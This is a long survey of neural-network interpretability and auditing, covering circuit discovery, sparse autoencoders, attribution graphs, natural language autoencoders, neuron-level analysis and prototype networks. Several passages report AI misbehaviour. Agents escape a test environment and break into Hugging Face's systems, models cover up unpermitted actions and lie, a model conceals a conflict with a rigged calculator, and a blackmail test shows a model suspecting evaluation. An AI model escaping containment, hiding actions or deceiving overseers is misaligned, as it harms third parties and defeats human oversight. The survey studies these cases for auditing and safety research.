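Another reply is that the ambiguity comes from insisting on logic gates. No one disputes that the neuron above adds its inputs. The disagreement starts when someone translates addition into "and" or "or", so a researcher could stay closer to the arithmetic, though the explanation would be harder to read.

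Méloux and colleagues also consider a pragmatic view, on which an explanation is good enough if it allows people to predict and control the model. Physicists, for example, accept two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but give identical predictions. If uniqueness matters, they suggest stricter tests that account for all of a network's activations and require a justification for whatever the explanation leaves out. In their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation wasn't enough to narrow the candidates to one.

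The pragmatic view seems fine for an engineer who wants to fix a fault. It is less satisfying for a court, which could have several valid explanations of a risk score and still not know how the model produced it.

This may not apply to models with millions of inputs, where an explanation has to pass many more tests than it does for XOR. Méloux and colleagues answer that anyone who expects the problem to vanish at scale should show why. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of a particular group of neurons in pre-trained language models from three families. Alternative groups were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

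Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, returned to GPT-2 small and the task with Mary and John. The study ran 15,840 combinations of analysis settings, all taken from published software. A fixed program then turned each circuit into the kind of statement that a company might file under the EU's AI Act. About half of the combinations, 7,561, produced a statement. Two of those combinations chosen at random gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement (41%) attributed the behaviour to the model's early layers, and the next most common (28%) to its late layers.

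This probably overstates how often careful experts would disagree. A third of the statements came from circuits with only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections, and accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on a circuit's size. Nobody should accept an explanation that picks the right name about as often as a coin toss. But when Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and looked only at which layers the statements pointed to, the statements still differed 27% of the time. So two auditors with the same model and software could file contradictory documents without either making a mistake.

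Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for copying a word from earlier in a sequence. They varied how common the words were, and the circuits for rare and common words looked different. But connections specific to one kind of word also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. As a check, they built small networks that used two mechanisms, and the same tests detected the difference.

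Mahale tried a similar defence on the GPT-2 circuits and found that it failed, because the circuits tended to get different sentences right. The two results are compatible because Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the same discovery method and changed the inputs, while most of the variation in Mahale's study came from the choice of method. Changing only the sample of sentences made almost no difference in Mahale's study. An auditor who wants a stable answer would do better to fix the method in advance and repeat the analysis than to hope that any competent method will find the same circuit.

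### Open models that nobody understands

Access to the weights removes secrecy but not complexity. Anyone can download GPT-2 small, and its circuit for names is the most studied in any language model, yet researchers still disagree about which parts of the model belong to that circuit. If Rudin is right, COMPAS is the opposite case, because it is secret but simple enough to follow.

Access can also help people who understand very little of what they see. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* by training small networks to act as auditors and varying how much of the audited model each network could access.

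More access hardly helped in estimating how differently a model treats two groups on average. It reduced the error in the estimated gap by 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditor network was reasonably large. This makes sense because the gap is a difference in the model's outputs.

Access mattered much more when the developer might be cheating. In another test, the developer sometimes reported the model's answer to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. Auditors who saw only the yes-or-no answer did no better than chance at spotting this, with an AUC of 0.50. On average, AUC rose by 0.08 when they also saw the model's raw score, by another 0.06 with the activations of the last hidden layer, and by a further 0.05 with those of the first. Faking a whole set of activations that fits the input is harder than giving a false answer.

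The last test was detecting lies told by four large language models. An auditor with 100 transcripts and one layer of activations scored 0.92, while one with 3,000 transcripts and no activations scored 0.90. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on unfamiliar kinds of lies, and for some kinds extra access made the result worse. The auditor networks had apparently learned signs of the particular lies in their training data. These results are a good reason to give auditors activations, but they aren't evidence that anyone understood how the models lie.

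### What outside auditors can examine

Since a company can usually examine its own weights, the practical question is what everyone else can see. Casper and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access for auditors:

- Black-box access allows them to send inputs and read outputs.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as certain activations or the probabilities of different words.
- White-box access covers the weights and activations in full, and lets auditors retrain the model to see whether harmful abilities that its developers suppressed come back.
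- Outside-the-box access covers the surrounding facts, such as training data, documentation and the company's own test results.

They give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. Black-box auditors can only test for this by trying many conversations. If white-box auditors found that nothing in the model's activations distinguished conservative users from liberal ones, they would have much stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't adapt to either. But it is hard to show that the information is absent, since a failed search may only mean that the method was too weak.

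Companies worry about leaks, but Casper and colleagues think the risk is manageable. Auditors could run their analyses on the company's servers without being able to copy the weights, or work on site, as nuclear inspectors do. They also want every audit report to state what access the auditor had.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, put more emphasis on black-box access, which they consider the necessary minimum. Queries provide evidence about the particular system under audit and show how it would behave in practice, whatever is inside it. Their point is a useful corrective because even a perfect analysis of the weights is of little use if the company has deployed a different version. But it assumes that the company answers queries honestly. Goyal and colleagues dropped this assumption in their cheating test.

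At the start of 2026, outside auditors of the most advanced models had little access beyond querying them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) described access to internals as "highly limited" and dependent on the developer's discretion. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reported that evaluators often had days rather than weeks to do their work and couldn't verify much of what companies told them.

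The investigation of a security incident that summer showed how narrow this access could be. Autonomous agents built by OpenAI had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The nonprofit evaluator METR carried out the only outside investigation, with three researchers working at OpenAI's offices for six days. Goyal and colleagues report that the investigators had to keep to seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public.

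In September, leading companies promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research supports such access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), arguing that tests of a finished model come too late to catch problems that arise during development. It cites the Hugging Face incident as one such problem. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun receiving this kind of access and would publish its assessments.

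OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, including Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluators may get too few resources, or that companies may ignore their findings.

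These are all voluntary arrangements with the developers of the most advanced AI models, and they don't help a defendant who wants to know how COMPAS arrived at a score.

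## Studying a network through a second, simpler model

When Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small picks a name, they studied its attention heads and left its layers of neurons for later work. Neurons have a reputation for being hard to interpret. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer language model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater couldn't form a hypothesis about it. An automated project at OpenAI that year found that, even by its most generous measure, only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable. Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, recalls both results in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.

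If neurons have no clear meanings, the weights between them don't either, so printing every weight is little help. Most research on large models has therefore used a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, whose parts are easier to label. That second model is a surrogate, and Rudin objects that surrogates can match a black box while working differently. An autoencoder has to reproduce the network's activations, which is harder than matching its outputs, but it does so only approximately.

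### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

A sparse autoencoder approximates a layer's activations h as Dz, its dictionary of features times their strengths, and is trained to minimise ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The features leave an error, e = h − Dz, and the penalty on z causes part of it. Suppose the activations contain a feature of strength s, at right angles to all the others. The best z for that feature minimises (s − z)² + λz. Strengths can't be negative, so the best z is s − λ/2, or 0 if s is less than λ/2. If λ is 0.4, a feature of strength 3 gets 2.8, and one of strength 0.15 gets 0. The autoencoder therefore understates strong features and drops weak ones. Other penalties avoid shrinking the strong features, but any short list of features leaves something out.

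The error therefore contains more than noise, possibly including weak features, features too rare to be included in the dictionary, and patterns that no sum of features can capture. A network used in a hospital might represent pneumonia with a labelled feature while its response to a rare disease is contained in e, and nobody could tell this from the labels.

Researchers test whether the network uses what the autoencoder missed by replacing h with the reconstruction Dz and running the rest of the network on it. For language models, they usually measure the damage by the rise in loss. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that came next. It is measured in nats, and an extra 0.01 nats means the model typically gives the right token about 1% less probability.

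*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* estimated in 2024 that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually made a language model only about as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even less than a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying circuits requires autoencoders at several layers at once, which could make the loss in performance worse.

Published results often looked much better because papers reported them as percentages. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, rises to 2.2 with the autoencoder in place, and would rise to 12 if all the layer's activations were set to zero. The autoencoder has then "recovered" 98% of the loss.

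(12 − 2.2) / (12 − 2.0) = 98%

of the loss. Now suppose that loss falls with training compute C along the curve 1.7 + kC^(−0.15), where 1.7 is a floor that no amount of training can get below. The original model is 0.3 above the floor, and the model with the autoencoder is 0.5 above it. The compute needed to reach 0.5, as a share of the original's, is

(0.3 / 0.5)^(1/0.15) ≈ 0.03

So the same autoencoder recovers 98% of the loss but loses the benefit of about 97% of the training compute. The first figure is high because the comparison is with a severely damaged network. The compute figure is worse because each further improvement in loss takes far more compute than the last. Bushnaq points out that an autoencoder could miss half of a model's features, or even nine-tenths, and raise the loss by only a fraction of a nat.

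The researcher Leo Gao replied to Bushnaq, largely agreeing but adding that it also matters how well people can explain when each feature activates. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that the right curve is hard to find, which makes the conversion to compute unreliable. Nanda guessed that autoencoders could be useful anyway. That seems reasonable for someone looking for ideas to test, but an auditor who read only the features would in effect be auditing a weaker model than the one in use.

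### Tracing one prompt at a time

An autoencoder lists the features at one layer without explaining how the network computed them. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published *Circuit Tracing*, a method for following the computation from layer to layer on a single prompt:

1. They train transcoders. A transcoder takes what goes into a layer of neurons and predicts what comes out, using a small number of active features. In Anthropic's version, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and of every later one.
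2. They swap these features in for the neurons, which gives a replacement model. The attention heads stay as they were.
3. They run the original model on the prompt, record where its attention heads look, and fix the replacement model's attention to match. Wherever the features and the real neurons give different outputs, they add an error term. If the neurons put out 5 and the features add up to 4, the error term is 1.
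4. They draw an attribution graph, which links the words of the prompt to the active features and the features to the model's answer. With attention fixed, one feature's effect on another is its activation times a weight, so an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 contribute 1. They then delete the weakest links and give similar features a shared label.
5. They test the graph in the original model, by strengthening or suppressing features there and checking whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

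In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph ran from Dallas to features for Texas, and then to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features in the original model with California features, it answered Sacramento. A surrogate fitted to the model's answers could have paired Dallas directly with Austin, and the researchers could not have used such a surrogate to predict the change to Sacramento.

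In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a similar graph to investigate a fault in Claude Opus 4.6. They gave the model a sum whose answer is 491, told it to use a calculator tool, and rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. In the graph, features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model was reading the question, and these influenced its reply more than the feature for the tool's 92. The model had apparently worked out the answer before it called the tool. A person affected by a single decision might want this kind of explanation.

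After step 3, the replacement model's output exactly matches the original's, but only because the error terms make up the difference. Anthropic reported that without the error terms and the fixed attention, the replacement model's top prediction for the next token matched the original's on about half of a varied set of prompts. The researchers also said that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successful cases captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

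An agreement rate of half is lower than those of the misleading surrogates for risk scores, one of which matched 95% of decisions while using the wrong variable. But the rates aren't really comparable, since a yes-or-no decision is much easier to match by chance than one token out of many thousands. The success rate of a quarter is more discouraging, because a patient can't choose to be one of the cases that the method explains.

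| | Surrogate fitted to outputs | Circuit tracing |
|---|---|---|
| What it has to match | The final output | The output of each layer of neurons |
| What it keeps from the original | Nothing | The attention heads |
| What happens when it is wrong | The error may go unnoticed | Error terms record how much is missing, and where |
| How researchers can test it | Compare outputs on new cases | Change features inside the original model |
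| What one explanation covers | Every input | One prompt |
| Who can build it | Anyone who can query the model | Someone with the weights |

The error terms partly address Rudin's worry that an inexact explanation fails in unknown places. If most of the influence on an answer passes through error terms, the researcher knows that the graph explains little of that answer.

A transcoder can still use the wrong variable. If two features nearly always occur together in the training data, it can use one where the neurons use the other and match their output almost as well. ProPublica's linear model could have made the same mistake with race and age. Unlike ProPublica, researchers with the network's weights can change one of the two features in the original network and see which one matters.

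Anthropic's transcoders can also skip steps. Because a feature can contribute to every later layer, an early feature could directly supply a result that the original network computes in two stages. The replacement model would then match the network's output at each layer while misrepresenting how the network produced it. The replacement model also takes its attention patterns directly from the original network, so the graph can trace what information an attention head moved, but not why the head attended to those positions.

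### Activations put into words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got their first clue about the rigged calculation from another kind of surrogate, the natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026. It replaces the dictionary of features with ordinary sentences.

The method uses two modules, both of which start as copies of the language model under study. The first, the activation verbalizer, receives an activation h from a middle or late layer and writes a few paragraphs about it. The second, the activation reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild h. Training rewards both modules for making

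‖h − AR(z)‖²

small on average, where z is now the text and AR(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. The verbalizer learns by trial and error. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that gave the best reconstructions.

The fraction of variance explained measures the quality of the reconstruction. Guessing the average activation every time would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so their error was still 20–40% of the error from guessing the average.

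This objective doesn't reward text for being true, or even readable. If the words "lamp lamp zebra" helped the reconstructor, training would favour them. A verbalizer that reproduced the original prompt word for word would also do very well without explaining anything, since the reconstructor is a copy of the model's own early layers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues kept the text readable by first training both modules on summaries written by another Claude model, and by penalising the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point.

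They then ran several checks on whether the text means what it appears to mean:

- They looked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the text, shuffling its bullet points and translating it into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.
- They edited the text and used the change to steer the model. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit". They rewrote the description of its activation to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model dropped the rabbit, and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings, but the steering worked only about half of the time.
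- They tried the same thing where the edited word could not simply leak into the answer. A user asked the model for an odd number, while its instructions hinted that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model nearly always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common.
- They compared the text with a sparse autoencoder's features and found strong agreement, although the text was often more specific than any feature.

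The second steering experiment is probably the best evidence that the text can capture something the model is using. The descriptions also helped diagnose a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. They suggested that the model kept representing the user as someone whose first language wasn't English. This led the researchers to training data in which somebody had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

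Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the text also contains many false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, the description mentioned a chronicle that the passage never names. Further training did not reduce such errors, and the quality of the writing steadily declined as training continued. Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about details, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to tell whether any particular claim was true.

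These error rates all concern claims about the prompt, which anyone can check by reading it. Claims about what the model believes are more interesting, but nobody can check them directly. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer but did not. Its written reasoning did not include the possibility that the situation was artificial, but the verbalizer's text included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". To check whether such text reflects real suspicion, the researchers varied how realistic the tests were, and found that signs of suspicion became rarer as realism increased. These signs also appeared in only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing tests.

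That is good evidence about averages over many transcripts. For a single case, a natural language autoencoder has the faults Rudin described, perhaps more than any other method in the field. It explains one black box with two more, each about as hard to understand as the first, and its wrong explanations are fluently written. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using it to suggest hypotheses and checking those by other means, as they did with the attribution graph for 491.

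### Cammarata's case for reading neurons directly

In an essay that Goodfire published in October 2026, Cammarata argues that researchers may not need surrogates. Cammarata was the second author of *Zoom In*, whose examples persuaded many people that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Cammarata now thinks those examples were misread.

One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, summarises a new interpretation, that the neuron detects a V shape common to both. A car feature also seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, from which later layers could recover it. Cammarata says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

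InceptionV1's last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata attributes this to the network's architecture, and reports that after some now-standard improvements, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret, with the same training data and network size. Under superposition, neurons in a smaller network should each combine more unrelated things. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller ones instead covered broader categories, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car.

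For language models, the main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model. A neuron there can have a positive or a negative activation, and each sign, or "pole", can do a different job. The audit's estimates were:

| Share of neuron poles | Finding |
|---|---|
| About 90% | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| About 7% | Two related jobs |
| About 2–4% | Not yet understood |

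Cammarata explains the offshoots by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect more things in small steps during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it detected an arbitrary mixture.

The percentages depend on judgement. Cammarata says that they shift with the cut-off for weak activations and with what counts as one job, and advises against treating them as precise. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. A reader who defines a theme loosely will count these as one, but a loose enough definition can relate almost any two things. Cammarata calls the whole essay a working hypothesis.

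Two later studies tested parts of it. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons that one model was using at each layer and found that its loss rose by 2.9%. They conclude that neurons are sparse, easy to describe briefly, and predictable. As with the earlier percentages, this rise is larger than it sounds. On the illustrative curve above, a 2.9% rise would take a model from a loss of 2.0 to about 2.06, the loss of a model trained with roughly 30% of the compute.

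In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output, whereas earlier studies had mostly looked at what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds the name "John". They found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they reported that neurons steered models about as well as trained tools did, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

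Critics have mostly questioned how much follows from readable neurons. Chris Potts of Stanford University, cited in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, called the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because labeling a neuron falls far short of explaining what millions of neurons do together.

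The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number of neurons needed rose about twentyfold, so an explanation of a single prediction has to cover far more neurons in the larger model.

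testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts Goodfire's results rest on. Explanations that work on ordinary documents may fail on gibberish, on attempts to trick the model, or on patterns that it meets for the first time in the prompt, which are the cases where people most need to know what it will do. The post suggests a simple test, which is whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour any better than reading the prompt would.

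If Cammarata is right, researchers could study the original network, and Rudin's complaint about surrogates would be much weaker. Her complaint about complexity would remain, because a model with a million neurons has two million poles, and the 2–4% that nobody understands would number 40,000 to 80,000.

### Connections that do no work

Readable neurons or features also don't guarantee readable connections. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, Anthropic, 2026) studies this problem in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters.

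The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, and its layers pass information through a channel of 256 numbers. Each possible current token has a direct connection to each possible next token, which makes about 16.8 million connections. Only about 2.1 million parameters control them, so training can't set each one separately. Strengthening a useful connection also shifts unrelated ones. Connections that are useless or harmful are called interference weights.

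For instance, the model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE", whose last two tokens are "IN" and "E". But the strongest direct connection from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Someone reading the weights would think this connection was an important rule, although it only makes the model's predictions worse.

Turner and colleagues measured each connection in two ways. Its helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they remove it, so a harmful connection has a negative value. Its effectiveness is how much it moves the model's predictions, whether for better or worse, which they estimate as

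½ E[Varₚ(a)]

Here, a is what the connection adds to the score of each possible next token, and the variance weights each token by its probability p. Suppose a connection adds 2 to the score of one token. If that token has a probability of 0.3, the effectiveness is ½ × 4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If its probability is 0.0001, the effectiveness is about 0.0002. A strong connection to a very unlikely token therefore has very low effectiveness, and the one from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the best connections from "IN".

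To study the whole model, they fitted a transcoder to its layer of neurons and wrote out every connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs. This increased the number of weights from 2.9 million to about 331 million. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Nearly all of the most effective connections were helpful.

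In a random sample, about 48% of the connections were helpful on average. Even a strict count still left tens of millions to interpret, several times the number of parameters in the original model. An estimated 2.4% of the connections could supply 90% of the total benefit, but reaching 99% would take 13.6%. Leaving out the last 10% of the benefit would not be worthwhile if it included the exceptions that matter most in a high-stakes decision.

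One feature in the model had the same problem as the small made-up network, in which two copies of g cancelled out. The feature detects line breaks in computer code, but its largest incoming weights were from positions in the text, as if it depended on how far into the text a word was. A second route through the attention heads carried almost exactly the opposite signal, so position hardly mattered. A researcher who read only the first set of weights would have described the feature wrongly.

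Turner and colleagues suspect that a better choice of units would make the model sparser, and they don't conclude that it has no readable description. Their result is still a problem for anyone hoping to read a network like a program. Tokens need no interpretation, so a bad dictionary can't have caused the false lead from "IN" to "utions". Connections between neurons pass through the same narrow channel, so Cammarata's neurons would probably have similar false leads between them.

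Attribution graphs avoid this problem by covering one prompt at a time, since a connection to a token has no effect on a prompt that doesn't involve that token. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) say in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that avoiding the problem was the main reason for developing the graphs. But a hundred graphs explain only a hundred prompts, and we still have to guess what the model would do on the next one. Olah had originally argued for reading the weights because they describe what a network does on every input.

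### Two laboratories change their priorities

The two best-known teams in the field have since moved away from complete reverse engineering. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the Google DeepMind team had spent the past year shifting to what they call pragmatic interpretability. They now choose problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe, and measure progress on test tasks that stand in for those problems, so that they can find out by experiment when an approach isn't working. Their approach includes much work that isn't mechanistic. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected that it was being tested as an influence on this decision.

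Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes the team's earlier aim as fully understanding how models work by breaking them into interpretable parts. The team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is urgency. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it riskier to rely on reading what they write. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and investigators need to know why. The other reason is that fully explaining models has proved difficult, while turning activations into text has gone better than expected. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

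Some researchers, such as Leo Gao, disagree with the change and still want a full understanding from the bottom up. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* describes their continuing debate with pragmatists and argues that each side is missing something. Goodfire's work on neurons and research on sparse models linked to ordinary ones both still aim for that full understanding.

The laboratories have conceded that nobody will soon produce a complete and readable account of a leading model, though not that such an account is impossible. This doesn't affect whether the small circuits that researchers have already found are faithful, but it does change what the field can offer in reply to Rudin. A monitor that flags suspicious behaviour for people to investigate can be useful even if its explanations are often wrong, much as a heat map could have exposed the X-ray network that relied on the word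 "portable". Rudin had no objection to that use, but she did object to relying on such an explanation to justify a decision about a particular person, and neither laboratory claims that its tools are ready for that.

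## Image and concept models designed to show their reasoning

People can understand the three rules that CORELS found for predicting rearrest because each input, such as a person's age, already means something to them. A photograph's inputs are many thousands of pixels, and no short rule about individual pixels could identify a husky. For images, Rudin and others have therefore kept the neural network but redesigned its last few steps so that it has to reach its answer through comparisons or named properties that people can inspect.

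### "This looks like that"

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018), which Rudin co-wrote, introduced ProtoPNet, a network that classifies a photograph by comparing parts of it with prototypes, which are stored patches of its training photographs. In the main test, the network had ten prototypes for each of the 200 bird species in CUB, a standard dataset of photographs.

1. An ordinary image network turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid. Each cell contains a list of numbers representing one region of the image.
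2. ProtoPNet measures the distance d between each cell and each prototype, which is the list of numbers for a patch such as a cardinal's head.
3. It converts each distance into a similarity score, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant. It keeps only the highest score for each prototype.
4. It multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up for each species. The species with the highest total is the answer.

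This example uses invented numbers for a photograph of a cardinal. The only other candidate species is the summer tanager, which is also red but has no crest. The constant ε is 0.0001, and each prototype counts only toward its own species, with a weight of 1.

| Prototype | d² to the closest cell | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Cardinal's head | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| Cardinal's wing | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| Tanager's head | 1 | 0.7 |
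| Tanager's wing | 0.1 | 2.4 |

The cardinal gets 7.0 points and the tanager 3.1, which the network would convert into a 98% probability for the cardinal. The wings don't affect the result, so a reader can see that it depends on the head.

Training pulls the patches of each species towards that species' prototypes and away from those of other species. The algorithm then replaces each prototype with the nearest real patch from a training photograph of the same species, so that every prototype can be shown as a picture. Finally, it pushes the weights between a species and other species' prototypes towards zero, so that the network relies less on reasoning such as "this is a cardinal because it doesn't look like a jay".

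Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six existing networks and compared each version with the unconstrained original. ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points below the original's (78.0% against 81.5%) to 2.9 points above it (78.0% against 75.1%). Combining three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, about as good as some of the best networks of the time, but the combined model could have up to 6,000 prototypes. These figures are for photographs cropped to the bird. On full photographs, the three individual networks they reported scored between 73% and 76%.

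### Predictions that pass through named concepts

A prototype has a picture but no name. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) proposed making a network predict named concepts first, then predict its answer from those alone. Developers create the layer of concepts, called the bottleneck, by resizing a layer to have one neuron per concept and training each neuron to match labels that people have supplied.

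One of their models graded arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. Its typical error was 0.418 grades, slightly better than the 0.441 of an ordinary network. On the CUB bird photographs, with 112 concepts such as wing colour, the best bottleneck model misclassified 19.9% of photographs, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

The main attraction is that a person can correct a concept and see the answer change. Suppose, in a simplified model, that

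grade = 0.6 × narrowing + 0.4 × bone spurs

and that the network reads narrowing as 2 and bone spurs as 3, which gives a grade of 2.4. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and sets it to 0. The grade drops to 1.2.

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by substituting the values that radiologists recorded. Correcting just two concepts cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. They suggest that a radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but say that only studies with real users could establish this. But in one model that they trained mainly to get the grade right, substituting the true concept values made the grades slightly worse, because the model's concept scores no longer closely matched the concepts they were named after.

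"Concept Bottleneck Models" also tests whether probes can recover the same concepts from an ordinary network. The probes were wrong about 9% of the bird concepts, compared with 3% for the bottleneck model, and they also did worse on the knee X-rays. This is a point in favour of designing for interpretability, since a network trained without a doctor's concepts may not represent them in a form that is easy to read.

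### What "inherently interpretable" covers

Chen and colleagues say that ProtoPNet's explanations are "actually used during classification and are not created posthoc". *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (2017) describes an earlier network of this type and calls that network's explanations "loyal to what the network actually computes". These claims are right about the last step, because nobody fitted a surrogate and deleting the cardinal's head prototype from the example would remove exactly 4.6 points.

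But an ordinary deep network produces the lists of numbers in the grid, and so determines which patches count as close. The closeness of two patches is a fact about the model, but the reader supplies the reason for it, perhaps that both have a red crest, and the model could be responding to something else. A concept bottleneck likewise leaves unexplained how the pixels lead to the score for "bone spur". Madsen and colleagues made a similar complaint about modular networks, whose steps have readable names even though the computation inside each step is opaque.

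Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, respond to Rudin's argument. They write that "Inherent interpretability is a claim until proven otherwise." Researchers, they argue, should test it the way they test post-hoc explanations. They separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge using a risk score, because the judge will rely on it. They expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful and would rather measure whether it is faithful enough for a particular task or kind of input.

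That seems the right standard for prototype networks because their explanations are very plausible. A picture of one bird's head beside another looks like a reason for the classification even if the network didn't compare them the way a person would.

### Where the network and people disagree about similarity

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tried to make ProtoPNet match prototypes to absurd places in photographs. They added noise too faint for people to notice, changing each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 255. In one photograph, the network then closely matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach, though it still named the species correctly. They tried to move the matches for the five best-matching prototypes in each of 200 photographs, and with one network they moved at least one of the five in 99.5% of photographs.

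Their other experiment is more worrying, because carefully designed noise is unlikely to turn up in a hospital by accident. They compressed the training photographs of half the species as low-quality JPEG files, which people could hardly tell from the originals. Three ProtoPNets were right 80–82% of the time on test photographs compressed in the same pattern, but only 45–50% of the time on uncompressed ones. The networks had learned to rely on traces of compression, yet the explanations still showed heads matched with heads. Something similar could happen if a hospital took most of its cancer images on one scanner and most of its healthy ones on another.

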